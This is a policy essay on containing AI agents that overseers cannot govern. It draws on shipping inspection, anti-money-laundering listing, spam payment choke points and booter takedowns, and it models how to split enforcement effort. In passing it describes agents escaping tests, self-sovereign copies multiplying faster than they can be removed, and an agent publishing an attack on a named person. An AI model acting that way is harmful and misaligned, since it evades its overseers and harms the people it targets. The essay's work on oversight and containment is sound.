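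Judgements like this are open to dispute, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that some member states have expressed reservations about the concept. A government can more easily complain of bias about a judgement of its whole country than about a fixed rule, based on kilograms, that treats everyone alike.

American and European AI laws resemble the old safeguards because they use thresholds of computing power or revenue to assign the strictest duties. These are reasonable indicators of what a company could do, but they won't reveal an unreported training run or a test with the model's protections switched off. A regulator could instead map the routes to a serious incident at each developer, such as theft of a model's parameters or an agent's escape from a test, and check the most likely ones. The nuclear comparison is weaker for detecting secret work, because producing bomb material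 takes scarce materials and specialised plants, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model onto an ordinary disk.

### Inspecting ships whose own governments don't

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, known as its "flag state", which is supposed to enforce safety rules on board. Some flag states do this badly. Port state control works even if they don't improve, because it lets the country where a ship docks inspect it, wherever it is registered. The inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and they can ban persistent offenders from their ports.

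European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained 688 ships and issued 19 bans, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They select ships using risk profiles that depend partly on the record of each ship's flag. The latest performance lists have been used in these profiles since July 2026, according to a separate Paris MoU announcement (2026).

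The lists sort flags into white, grey and black by the number of detentions over three years. To allow for chance, a flag goes on the black list only if its detentions exceed

0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93),

where N is the number of inspections. The formula treats a detention rate of 7% as the norm, and a flag whose true rate was 7% would exceed the limit only about one time in 20. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections, which gives a limit of 15. They had 44 detentions.

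| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 6% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections in those years but 20% of detentions, so the flag is a useful guide to risk. It is harder to establish whether the inspections make shipping safer. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports 35,546 inspections that year under an equivalent agreement in Asia and the Pacific, and presents a fall in accidents, closely correlated with the detention rate there, as proof of success. Newer ships or better navigation equipment could have contributed to the same trend. In the Paris region, the detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the inspectors have found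 no single cause.

A port can put pressure only on ships whose operators want to use it. Since Western countries imposed sanctions on Russian oil, a "shadow fleet" of tankers has carried the oil past European coasts to buyers elsewhere. Many have obscure owners, and some fly the flag of a country that never registered them. These ships can spill oil on the coast of a Paris MoU member without entering one of its ports. The Paris MoU (2025) refers to the "inherent limitations" of port inspection against such ships and calls for new strategies and more international cooperation.

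The shadow fleet also makes the inspection figures look better than they should. A tanker that stops calling at European ports disappears from the detention statistics but is still a danger as it sails past. Figures from a register of AI agents would be misleading in the same way if the worst operators avoided services that checked it.

### Warning banks about whole countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded, sets standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026), so hardly any government is entirely outside it. The outsiders in this regime are countries whose controls fall well short of the standards.

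The FATF assesses countries and publishes two lists. The grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), contains countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates. The blacklist is for those that haven't taken sufficient steps. On 30 October 2026 it consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and extra checks on business with Myanmar.

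Grey-listing works because foreign banks respond by examining payments more closely or closing accounts, even though it doesn't formally restrict any transaction. An overseer can therefore put pressure on an entire country by publishing its name, and banks bear most of the expense.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that foreign capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a fall of only 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, but they aimed to isolate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the assessment. When they compared flows just before and just after publication, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

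For a country with a quarterly GDP of $20 billion, a fall in foreign money equal to 2% of GDP is a loss of $400 million each quarter. Banks take longer to rebuild a relationship than to close an account, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the loss is recovered after delisting. This country would therefore get back $160 million to $280 million a quarter.

Earlier results were mixed. Kida and Paetzold describe a study that found little systematic effect on tax havens. Another found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but did not consistently send fewer.

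None of these figures shows that criminals laundered less money. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern pressure on formal finance, not laundering. Kida and Paetzold found that flows that national statistics can't account for rose slightly when a country was listed, which suggests that some money moved to informal channels, though too little to explain the whole fall.

The penalty is also badly matched to the offence. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. The cost of listing therefore depends on how much a country needs foreign finance, which may have little to do with how much dirty money passes through it. Honest businesses in listed countries also lose money.

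Algeria and Namibia left the FATF's grey list in June 2026, and Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco followed in October. Vietnam has moved more slowly, and the FATF has expressed significant concern about its progress, according to *International cooperation* by the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA. Iran and North Korea were already on the blacklist in early 2021. Wide-ranging sanctions had cut most of their ties to foreign banks, so being listed harmed them less than it would have harmed a country like Monaco.

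A public list of AI providers with weak controls could work similarly if business customers and insurers used it to decide whom to deal with. It would do little about anonymous operators, and attackers might use it to find out where to buy access.

### Start with a few members or with many?

The Montreal Protocol began with most of the main CFC consumers, while the FATF began with a small group of rich countries. Political scientists disagree about which approach is better. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, favour starting with a few committed members and admitting others as they become willing to accept strict rules. In this debate, an agreement is "broad" if many states join and "deep" if it demands a lot of its members.

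Gilligan explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute the same stretch of water. Without an agreement, the first would emit one unit, the second two, and so on up to eleven. Members vote on a single limit for all members, so the member in the middle decides. The limit is six if all eleven join, but three if only the five cleanest do. The totals below assume that no state emits more than it would have without an agreement.

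| Agreement | Limit | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 |
| Five cleanest states | 3 | 63 |
| All eleven states | 6 | 51 |
| Five at first, then all eleven under the original limit | 3 | 30 |

The small agreement is stricter than one that starts with everyone, but it achieves little at first because the worst polluters are outside it. It does better in the end only if the others later join without weakening the limit.

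Gilligan objects that members rarely need to have the same limit. The Montreal Protocol let countries emit different amounts, and so did the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In his model, states negotiate separate limits. Without a treaty, four of them would emit one unit each and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among the four cuts the total to 3.47. Including the fifth, with a loose limit of 1.34, cuts it to 2.18, partly because three of the others accept stricter limits in return. Broader membership therefore doesn't make the treaty in this model any shallower.

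Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in this model, which is that one refusal blocks the whole treaty. The fifth state would be better off outside, where it would get cleaner water through the others' efforts. It signs only because refusing would delay the treaty for everyone. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state, and an anonymous AI operator can't delay rules for OpenAI by declining to register.

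The evidence gives limited support to the idea that strict rules deter countries from joining treaties. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* reports that countries don't appear to avoid treaties that require deeper cooperation, and that offers of assistance substantially raise participation. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) calls the dilemma "too simple" because depth has several dimensions. For trade deals among several countries, Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group does discourage deep cooperation in a first agreement, but not in later ones. However, governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and may never propose one so strict that few would sign.

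Different rules for different members would suit AI oversight, since a light registration rule for hobbyists would not weaken strict rules for large developers. But Gilligan's result doesn't cover rules that must be the same for everyone, such as a shared format for agent identifiers. Reluctant participants could weaken that kind of standard for everyone.

### Making it expensive to stay outside

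In a 2015 article, the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs" as a remedy for free riding. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no group of countries that made substantial emissions cuts was stable without penalties, because each member gained by leaving, but small tariffs were enough to hold a large group together.

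A country joins such a club if

cost of meeting the club's rules < loss from the club's tariff.

Suppose a country exports $200 billion of goods a year to members of a climate club, and meeting the club's rules would cost it $4 billion a year after counting the benefits to itself. If it bears the whole cost of a 3% tariff, it loses $6 billion a year by staying out, so it joins. If the club then doubles its carbon price, the country has to cut emissions further, and because the last cuts are the most expensive, its cost might quadruple to $16 billion. The tariff would have to exceed 8% to keep it in. Nordhaus found that modest tariffs could sustain moderate carbon prices but not very high ones. Penalties on outsiders can widen a club, but the size of the penalty limits how strict the rules can be.

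The tariff applies to all goods, whereas the Montreal Protocol's restrictions applied to ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. The tariff can therefore influence a country that exports nothing polluting, but that country may retaliate, which can start a trade war.

For AI, a club of governments could limit sales of advanced chips or cloud services to countries that refuse to trace the operators of harmful agents. That might persuade a government that wants the chips. It would have less effect on a country whose companies already publish capable open-weight models, and no effect on the copies people have downloaded.

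### When the outsiders are software

All these regimes put pressure on someone who can decide to comply. A government that joins can order its factories, banks and shipowners to follow the rules. An AI agent can't take on duties for anyone else, so only its operator or the country where the operator lives can meaningfully join. The comparison with states is therefore useful for governments and large developers, weaker for self-hosted agents, and weakest for a self-sovereign agent with no operator.

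States are also few and permanent. The FATF can assess more than 200 jurisdictions one by one, and none of them can avoid the grey list by calling itself a new country. The members of Gilligan's treaty enforce compliance by threatening to stop cooperating for a time, which works because they will still be dealing with one another years later. An operator, however, can delete an agent and start another the next day. Tankers with false flags are a closer comparison than states, and port inspectors have handled them worst. But even a tanker is easier to find than an agent, because it is large and has to sail along a coast where boats can patrol.

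Penalties on outsiders work only if the outsiders need something from members. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol wanted to sell to members, and grey-listed countries want access to foreign banks. An agent that earns money may need a payment service, but one that runs on its owner's laptop and publishes insults needs only an internet connection.

There may also be less time to bring outsiders into an AI regime. The Montreal Protocol took 20 years to grow from 29 states to all of them, and the damage from CFCs built up slowly enough for that to be worthwhile. Open-weight models may match the hacking ability of today's best closed models within months. If they do, even a club that doubled its membership every year would still be small when outsiders caught up.

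## Can overseers limit the harm from agents they cannot govern?

An overseer that can't find an agent's operator may still be able to cut off something the agent needs or protect its targets. Cutting off supplies is easiest at a choke point, a service that many actors need and few firms provide. Card companies, police and researchers have spent years looking for choke points in online crime, and their results give some idea of what to expect with AI agents.

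### Cutting off spammers' payments

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how spam makes money. Over three months they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the sites and bought some of the goods. One order for Viagra involved a web address registered in Russia, a server in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in India.

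A defender could try to interrupt the sale at any of these points. Levchenko and colleagues compared them by what an interruption would cost the seller:

cost to the seller = price of a replacement + sales lost while arranging it.

Many web addresses cost less than a dollar, and servers were plentiful. But an account for taking card payments took days or weeks to open, and few banks would knowingly accept sellers who advertised through spam. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was one the researchers had not seen before.

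The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that this raises civil-liberties issues, although similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling.

Brand owners soon tried something close to this. They bought counterfeit products and complained to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for pharmaceuticals and counterfeit software over two years. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using its account at that bank within 30 days of a complaint.

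| Next orders after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks but made them only slightly more likely to stop taking orders. Changing banks could still be expensive, because a risky seller was likely to lose the revenue its old bank had held back, which was sometimes more than $1 million.

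Software sellers fared worse than drug sellers. Six of the 16 software accounts that received complaints had no later successful orders, compared with eight of the 44 that didn't. These numbers are small, but sellers also announced that programmes were closing. One software manufacturer had targeted every programme and pursued each new account as it appeared. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough, and their business was larger and more profitable.

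McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs, but that putting sellers out of business takes focus. This fits the earlier argument for concentrating enforcement. An overseer with a small budget may achieve more by pursuing one essential service relentlessly than by complaining about several.

The surviving sellers adapted. Some demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which also put off real customers. One marketer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised the nature of their business. The share of the drug payments carrying the wrong business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by the end of the study. A few software sellers tried Bitcoin, apparently without success.

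### Closing down attack sellers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action affected the number of attacks. They counted attacks with decoy computers that recorded attempts to use them, and adjusted for seasonal patterns and the general growth in attacks.

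| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man involved with a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, alongside other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
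| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidental. Differences between countries make that less likely. After police closed Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, presumably in retaliation.

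Closing a marketplace that many booters shared had the longest effect, and later seizures of individual sites had less lasting results. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a campaign in which police seized 49 booter addresses in December 2022 and 13 more the following May. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave, but for at most about six weeks, and some of that fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. The second wave had little effect.

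More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. Their new addresses received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. The campaign therefore hurt many sellers even though customers could soon buy attacks elsewhere.

Losing PayPal also hurt booters. Collier and colleagues cite research that found only 11% of former PayPal customers of vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

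One of the cheapest measures targeted customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought adverts warning people who searched for booters that using them to attack others was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds but note that the apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts ended. An overseer could use search adverts to warn people installing OpenClaw about insecure settings, without needing to know who they are. In the trials described earlier, leaflets did not persuade businesses to register, but an advert can reach people just as they are deciding what to install.

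### Computing power

Many agents run on computers rented from companies that can refuse to serve them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud providers verify their customers' identities, keep records of their use and turn away unverified customers who want more than a set amount of computing power. Regulators would inspect the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks that would also cover who owns a customer company and why it wants the computing power. It cites a precedent in an American executive order about foreign customers of cloud companies. The government revoked that order in January 2025.

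These proposals mainly concern training advanced models, which takes far more computing power than running one agent. Suppose providers check customers who use at least 100,000 chip-hours a month. An agent running day and night on a single chip uses about 720, so the provider would never check its operator. Lowering the threshold to catch such agents would also force students, hobbyists and small firms to prove who they are.

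Customers can also stay below a threshold by splitting their use among providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. The providers would have to combine their counts to catch customers who split their use.

Even a provider that knows its customer may not recognise a harmful agent. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses automatic monitoring for unusual patterns of computing, which could in principle reveal someone using AI heavily to search for security weaknesses, though such use might not stand out from ordinary work. Looking at what customers are doing would be more informative but more intrusive. According to the paper, monitoring on the necessary scale would probably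 not be legal or commercially viable. The paper also reports objections that identity checks conflict with privacy rules.

Waiting for a complaint is less intrusive, because most customers would never come under suspicion. In the tracing system that Chocron and colleagues propose, an authority acting for a victim asks the company that hosts the model to search its records of inputs, outputs, times and accounts. But the company keeps those records only for a limited time, so a victim who discovers an intrusion months later may be too late. A cloud provider could answer similar requests about the computers it rents out, if the victim can identify the right provider.

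### Accounts and payments

Agents often need accounts with email services, social networks or model providers, and these companies can close accounts or make them harder to open. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how people registered them in bulk. This didn't stop the trade. Higher prices matter to anyone who needs many accounts, but much less to someone who needs only one for a valuable fraud.

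Small increases in cost could stop an agent that has to support itself. On the figures from the blog-writing and MiniMax examples, an agent earns $200 a week and spends $168. If checks on accounts and hosting raised its costs by 20%, it would spend about $202 a week and start losing money. The same increase would also shut down a lawful agent with equally thin profits.

Overseers might also limit harm through banks and payment companies, but these companies' rules on identifying customers assume that the account holder is human. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, considers making payment platform operators responsible for identity checks and money-laundering controls on every agent that uses their platforms. A regulator could then supervise a few platforms instead of thousands of agents. The platforms could also watch for transfers split up to avoid reporting rules.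 Lawful users would lose some privacy, and people without acceptable identity documents could lose access altogether.

Platforms have no such control over an agent that keeps the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues explain that nobody can disable such a wallet through the payment system. But the agent still has to spend the money somewhere, and a company selling it computing power can ask who is paying. Overseers can then limit the agent through the sellers that accept cryptocurrency.

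Payment controls would probably achieve less against agents like this than they did against spammers. Spammers depended on ordinary shoppers who wanted to pay by card, but an agent buying computing power needs only one willing supplier. An agent whose operator pays its bills may not need to receive any payments.

### Slowing down copies

Controls on hosting and accounts affect both how fast new copies appear and how fast overseers can remove them. In the earlier example of 40 copies, if 12 new ones appear each week and overseers remove ten, the population grows by two a week. If identity checks at hosting companies block three of the new copies, only nine appear, and the population shrinks by one a week. At that rate, it would take 40 weeks to disappear.

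If hosting companies also share what they know about the agent, so that a complaint to one leads others to close matching accounts, removals might rise from ten to 14 a week. The population would then shrink by five a week and be gone in eight weeks. But if the three copies blocked each week find a host that makes no checks, the number of new copies would return to 12 a week and removing the whole population would take 20 weeks.

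In this example, a gap in coverage therefore slows removal but does not stop it. With a large enough gap, copying would outpace removal again, so participation by many hosts matters more than very strict checks at a few.

### Refusing to deal with unregistered agents

Shops, banks and other firms can also refuse to deal with an agent that can't show who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an organisation registers each of its agents in the name of a legal person who answers for it. The agent carries a credential recording what that person has authorised it to do, and firms check the credential before letting the agent into their systems.

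Under the proposal, a firm admits a copy of an agent only if the copy's credential derives from a registered agent's credential and the register lists it as a copy of that agent. The firm turns away any copy whose credential has expired or grants more authority than the original had. These rules would make it harder for an agent to register one copy while unregistered copies trade freely.

Blycha and colleagues point out that a firm can adopt this rule without waiting for others, and that each firm that adopts it gives its trading partners a reason to register. The Sri Lankan sawmill had a similar reason, because its customers needed an official stamp. But nobody has tested whether this incentive would work with agents, and the proposal lists empirical validation among its open questions. The first firms to adopt the rule could also lose business. If agents place 5% of a shop's orders and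 only a tenth of those agents are registered, the shop would lose 4.5% of its orders.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests changing firms' incentives by making them share liability for the harm an agent causes if they fail to check its registration. Suppose an order from an unregistered agent brings a shop $2 of profit, but one such order in 1,000 causes $5,000 of harm. If the shop has to pay half, its expected liability is $2.50 per order, so it does better to refuse.

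However, firms may not recognise an unregistered agent, because an agent using an ordinary web browser can pass for a person. Under this proposal, people shopping online would face only today's checks, so an agent posing as a person would avoid the new ones. A shop could prevent this by making every customer prove that they are human, but that would take time and reduce privacy even for people who have never used an agent.

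*How to Count AIs* also offers a lighter version that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This version is the better place to start, because banks already identify their customers, so checking agents as well would burden them less than it would an online bookshop.

A firm can't tell from a credential alone what an agent might do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, in which the firm also finds out which model the agent uses, what it may spend and how to revoke its authority. The firm has to repeat these checks because an agent can change its model or tools. Sealed processors can help, although they otherwise make oversight harder. Hu and Rong explain that such a processor can prove it is running a particular, unaltered program. A firm could demand that proof before trading, but someone would still need to establish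 that the program was safe.

If many firms used the same register to decide which agents to refuse, a small business might lose its bank, suppliers and web host because of one wrong entry. In their later paper, Hu and Rong argue that controls built into technical systems need democratic legitimacy and must be transparent and open to challenge. At a minimum, a register should give reasons for removing an agent and provide a quick appeal.

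### Protecting what agents attack

Security improvements work whether or not anyone knows who controls the attacking agent. Fixing the weakness in the Medicare portal beforehand would have kept out both OpenAI's agent and an anonymous criminal's. The British cyber agency thinks established security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, which is a strong argument for this kind of work.

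Protection alone can turn into a race with attackers, though. Google found that criminals adapted to its safeguards or looked for systems that were still vulnerable, so it also went after the services the criminals relied on. Similarly, large websites can pay specialist firms to filter out attack traffic from booters, but home connections and unprotected servers remain easy targets. An overseer that wants to reduce total harm should therefore help organisations that can't afford good protection, such as small clinics.

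AI may greatly reduce the work needed for some kinds of protection, possibly including formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property and a computer checks the proof. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years to write. The proof for seL4, an operating system component, took about 20 person-years. AI models that can write these proofs would make them practical for many more software projects.

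Testing can only show that software handles the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input within stated limits. A proof about a widely used software library benefits everyone who uses it, so one project can protect thousands of organisations that no inspector will visit. But the guarantee covers only the property that was proved. A proof that a program is free of memory errors, for example, does not stop an agent from logging in with a stolen password.

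Better software also does little against agents that deceive or harass people. MJ Rathbun needed only a place to publish its attack on Scott Shambaugh. A website can limit how often an unknown account may publish, or delete such a post, but readers may already have seen it.

### Agents that need very little from others

Controls on computing power and payments barely affect an agent that runs a downloaded model on its operator's own computer, because it needs no cloud provider, and it needs no income if the operator pays for the electricity. Identity checks at websites and better-protected targets can still affect it, because most kinds of harm require it to act on something outside that computer.

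Other agents may move to private or decentralised hardware if pressure on them increases. Hu and Rong point out that controls weaken if operators have this option and it is getting cheaper, even if not every agent uses it. Besides the decentralised computing markets described earlier, operators can use businesses that accept payment without asking who is paying. An overseer can press these businesses to change, but it may have no authority over those abroad.

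Choke points are therefore most promising against agents that must earn money, rent computers or open many accounts. They are weakest against a determined attacker who has suitable hardware and only a few targets. Their effects may fade as operators adapt, so an overseer should expect to repeat its interventions and keep measuring the harm.

### How much of the original choice remains

A small regulator can affect many operators it could never trace by working through other companies. If its ten inspectors make sure that 20 hosting companies check their customers and answer complaints, the effects reach everyone who rents from those companies. But while the inspectors do this, they can't review the developers of the most capable models, so the regulator still has to decide how much of their time should go to hosting companies.

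Protecting targets avoids more of the conflict between extension-first and severity-first, because it reduces harm from both the agents an overseer can govern and those it cannot. Software makers and the organisations at risk also provide much of this protection themselves. It is the only measure here that an overseer can justify without knowing how many agents it cannot govern.

Even with good protection and cooperative hosting companies, some agents on private hardware will defraud or harass people. An overseer can stop those agents for good only by finding their operators, and it will have to pull staff from other work to do so.

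## How should effort be divided, and when should the division change?

An overseer should spend its next unit of effort wherever that unit prevents the most harm. A unit might be one inspector's work for a year. For each unit, the overseer compares two quantities:

harm prevented by one more unit on severe risks, and harm prevented by one more unit on extension.

The overseer gives each unit of effort to whichever use would prevent more harm, and repeats the comparison until the budget runs out. If both uses end up with some effort, the last unit on each prevents about the same amount of harm, because otherwise moving a unit from one to the other would help. Lando and Shavell derive the same condition for a city that polices two districts at different intensities.

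The comparison should be between what the next unit of effort would achieve in each use, rather than the average achieved so far. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2012), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, compared what different kinds of tax audit brought in per dollar spent. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was spending $1.6 billion a year on audits of individuals and collecting $5.5 billion. Moving about $124 million to the more productive kinds could have raised another $1 billion a year, but only if each kind kept bringing in the same average amount per dollar. An agency that audits the most suspicious tax returns first will find less in the ones it adds. The IRS came to regard averages as less reliable, and in August 2020 it began using estimates of marginal revenue and cost for some audits.

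### An invented example

Suppose an overseer has ten units of effort a year. Severe risks within its reach cause 50 of harm, and each unit removes a tenth of what remains. The first unit prevents 5, the second 4.5 and the tenth 1.9. Agents outside its reach cause 30 of harm. Each unit of extension brings in 4% of the original outside population and halves the harm those agents do, so it prevents

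30 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Even the tenth unit does more good on severe risks, so all ten go there.

If the outside agents cause 150 of harm instead, each unit of effort spent on extension prevents 3. The fifth unit spent on severe risks prevents 3.3 and the sixth prevents just under 3, so the best split is five units on each.

Now suppose that half of the harm the overseer suppresses inside also reappears outside. The first unit of effort spent on severe risks then achieves a net reduction of only 2.5, less than a unit of extension prevents, so all ten units go to extension. But if the operators who join cause only a fifth of the average harm, a unit of extension again prevents only 0.6. The tenth unit spent on severe risks still prevents almost 1 after displacement, so all ten units go back to severe risks.

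The table gives the total harm prevented in each case.

| Case | All ten on severe risks | Five and five | All ten on extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside harm is 30 | **32.6** | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Outside harm is 150 | 32.6 | **35.5** | 30.0 |
| The same, and half the suppressed harm moves outside | 16.3 | 25.2 | **30.0** |
| The same, and joiners cause a fifth of average harm | **16.3** | 13.2 | 6.0 |

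In the second case, ten units of effort on severe risks prevent an average of 3.26 harm per unit, compared with 3 for extension. An overseer that compared averages would put everything into severe risks and prevent 2.9 less harm than it could have.

The last two rows differ only in who joins, which an overseer may not know in advance. If it guesses wrong and commits all its effort, it achieves 54% of the best result in one case and 37% in the other. An even split achieves more than 80% in both. So splitting the effort is a sensible precaution when the overseer can't tell which case it is in, even though it isn't the best choice in either.

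### The four quantities that decide the split

**Relative harm** matters most when the other three quantities favour extension. In the example, a unit of effort removes 10% of the remaining harm inside but only 2% of the original harm outside. Without displacement, and with average joiners, extension should get its first unit when outside harm passes about 97, nearly twice the harm inside, and the whole budget at 250. If the overseer found an easier way to trace operators, both thresholds would fall at lower levels of outside harm.

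Growth in outside harm can quickly change how effort should be divided. If outside harm starts at 30 and doubles every year, it passes 97 in less than two years. Open-weight models may catch up with today's leading models sooner than that, though the harm they cause may not grow as fast.

Growth in outside harm also makes it important to know how long the benefits of each kind of work last. Suppose an operator who joins stays for three years while outside harm doubles annually. One unit of extension prevents 0.6 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 4.2 in total harm. If the benefits of work on severe risks last only a year, only the first two units of that work prevent more harm than extension would, and the other eight should go to extension. If they also last three years, the tenth unit prevents 5.8 and all ten should go to severe risks. Securing a model's parameters may have lasting value, whereas a review of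 one test is soon out of date.

Displacement is likely to be greater for identity checks than for rules about how developers isolate their tests. An overseer therefore needs to estimate it separately for each measure instead of once for all severity-first work.

**Selection** depends on how the overseer looks for operators. In the registration trials, the people who joined tended to be those who found joining easy, so a registration drive for AI agents would probably attract less harmful operators than average. Investigators who start from victims' complaints would find more harmful ones. Suppose outside harm is 150 and a unit spent on complaints reaches only 1% of operators, but these cause ten times the average harm. It prevents

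150 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.5,

more than any unit in the example prevents on severe risks. The overseer should do this work first, until it runs out of such cases, even if it has decided against general registration.

### Gains that a simple count misses

Inspections also affect people who aren't inspected. In *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) estimate that each dollar the IRS spends on audits of individuals brings in $3 directly and between $5 and $20 indirectly, from the wider population of taxpayers. Counting only the direct revenue would therefore miss most of the benefit.

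Inspecting one operator of AI agents can make others more careful. This effect is probably larger among governable operators, because a known company can expect to be inspected next. An anonymous operator who believes nobody can find them has little reason to worry about inspections elsewhere. But if an overseer traces one such operator and publicises the case, others may become more careful. The overseer should check whether this happens before deciding that tracing is too expensive.

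Deciding one unit at a time also fails when the first units achieve nothing. Suppose a tracing system takes four units of effort to build, after which each further unit reduces harm by 6. An overseer deciding one unit at a time would never put the first unit into tracing, because that unit would prevent more harm if used on severe risks. Yet putting all ten units into tracing would reduce harm by 36, compared with 32.6 for severe risks. An overseer therefore has to compare whole plans when a project takes a lot of effort before it prevents any harm. The earlier tax example had the same feature, since audits deterred nobody until the audit rate reached 10%.

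### Is it cheaper to act early?

Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, argue that preventing an illegal market from growing costs less than shrinking it afterwards. If the US government banned menthol cigarettes, they say, illegal sales would probably rise, and with the same number of investigators the market could tip towards widespread violation, as in the parking example. They call this enforcement swamping. They recommend increasing enforcement before such a ban, and say the increase need not be permanent.

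The same could happen with AI operators. Suppose a regulator can trace and fine 20 unregistered operators a year, the fine is $50,000, and staying unregistered saves each operator $5,000. The tipping point is then 200 unregistered operators. If the regulator waits until there are 400, it has to trace 40 a year to make registration worthwhile again.

This argument rests on theory and simulations, not on a test of early against late enforcement. Altria, a tobacco company that would benefit from stricter action against untaxed competitors, funded the research under a contract. The paper states that the funders had no editorial control. The logic doesn't depend on the funding, but it does require that investigators can find at least some offenders.

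Research on illegal drugs supports a more qualified conclusion. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control* (Tragler, Caulkins and Feichtinger, 2001) models how a government should divide its spending as drug use spreads. If existing users draw in new ones and the government starts early, it should spend very heavily on both enforcement and treatment to cut the epidemic short. Otherwise it should try only to slow the growth, mainly through enforcement at first and increasingly through treatment. *Drug War Strategy* (2001), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, adds that controls must remain reasonably stringent to keep the epidemic from restarting. A short burst of early effort may therefore not be enough.

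Among AI agents, the case for early action is strongest for self-sovereign ones, because there are few of them and they could multiply. Suppose every 100 copies produce 30 new ones a week, and overseers can remove ten a week. Overseers can shrink a population of 20, which adds six a week, but not one of 40, which adds 12. Above about 33 copies, the population grows faster than overseers can remove copies.

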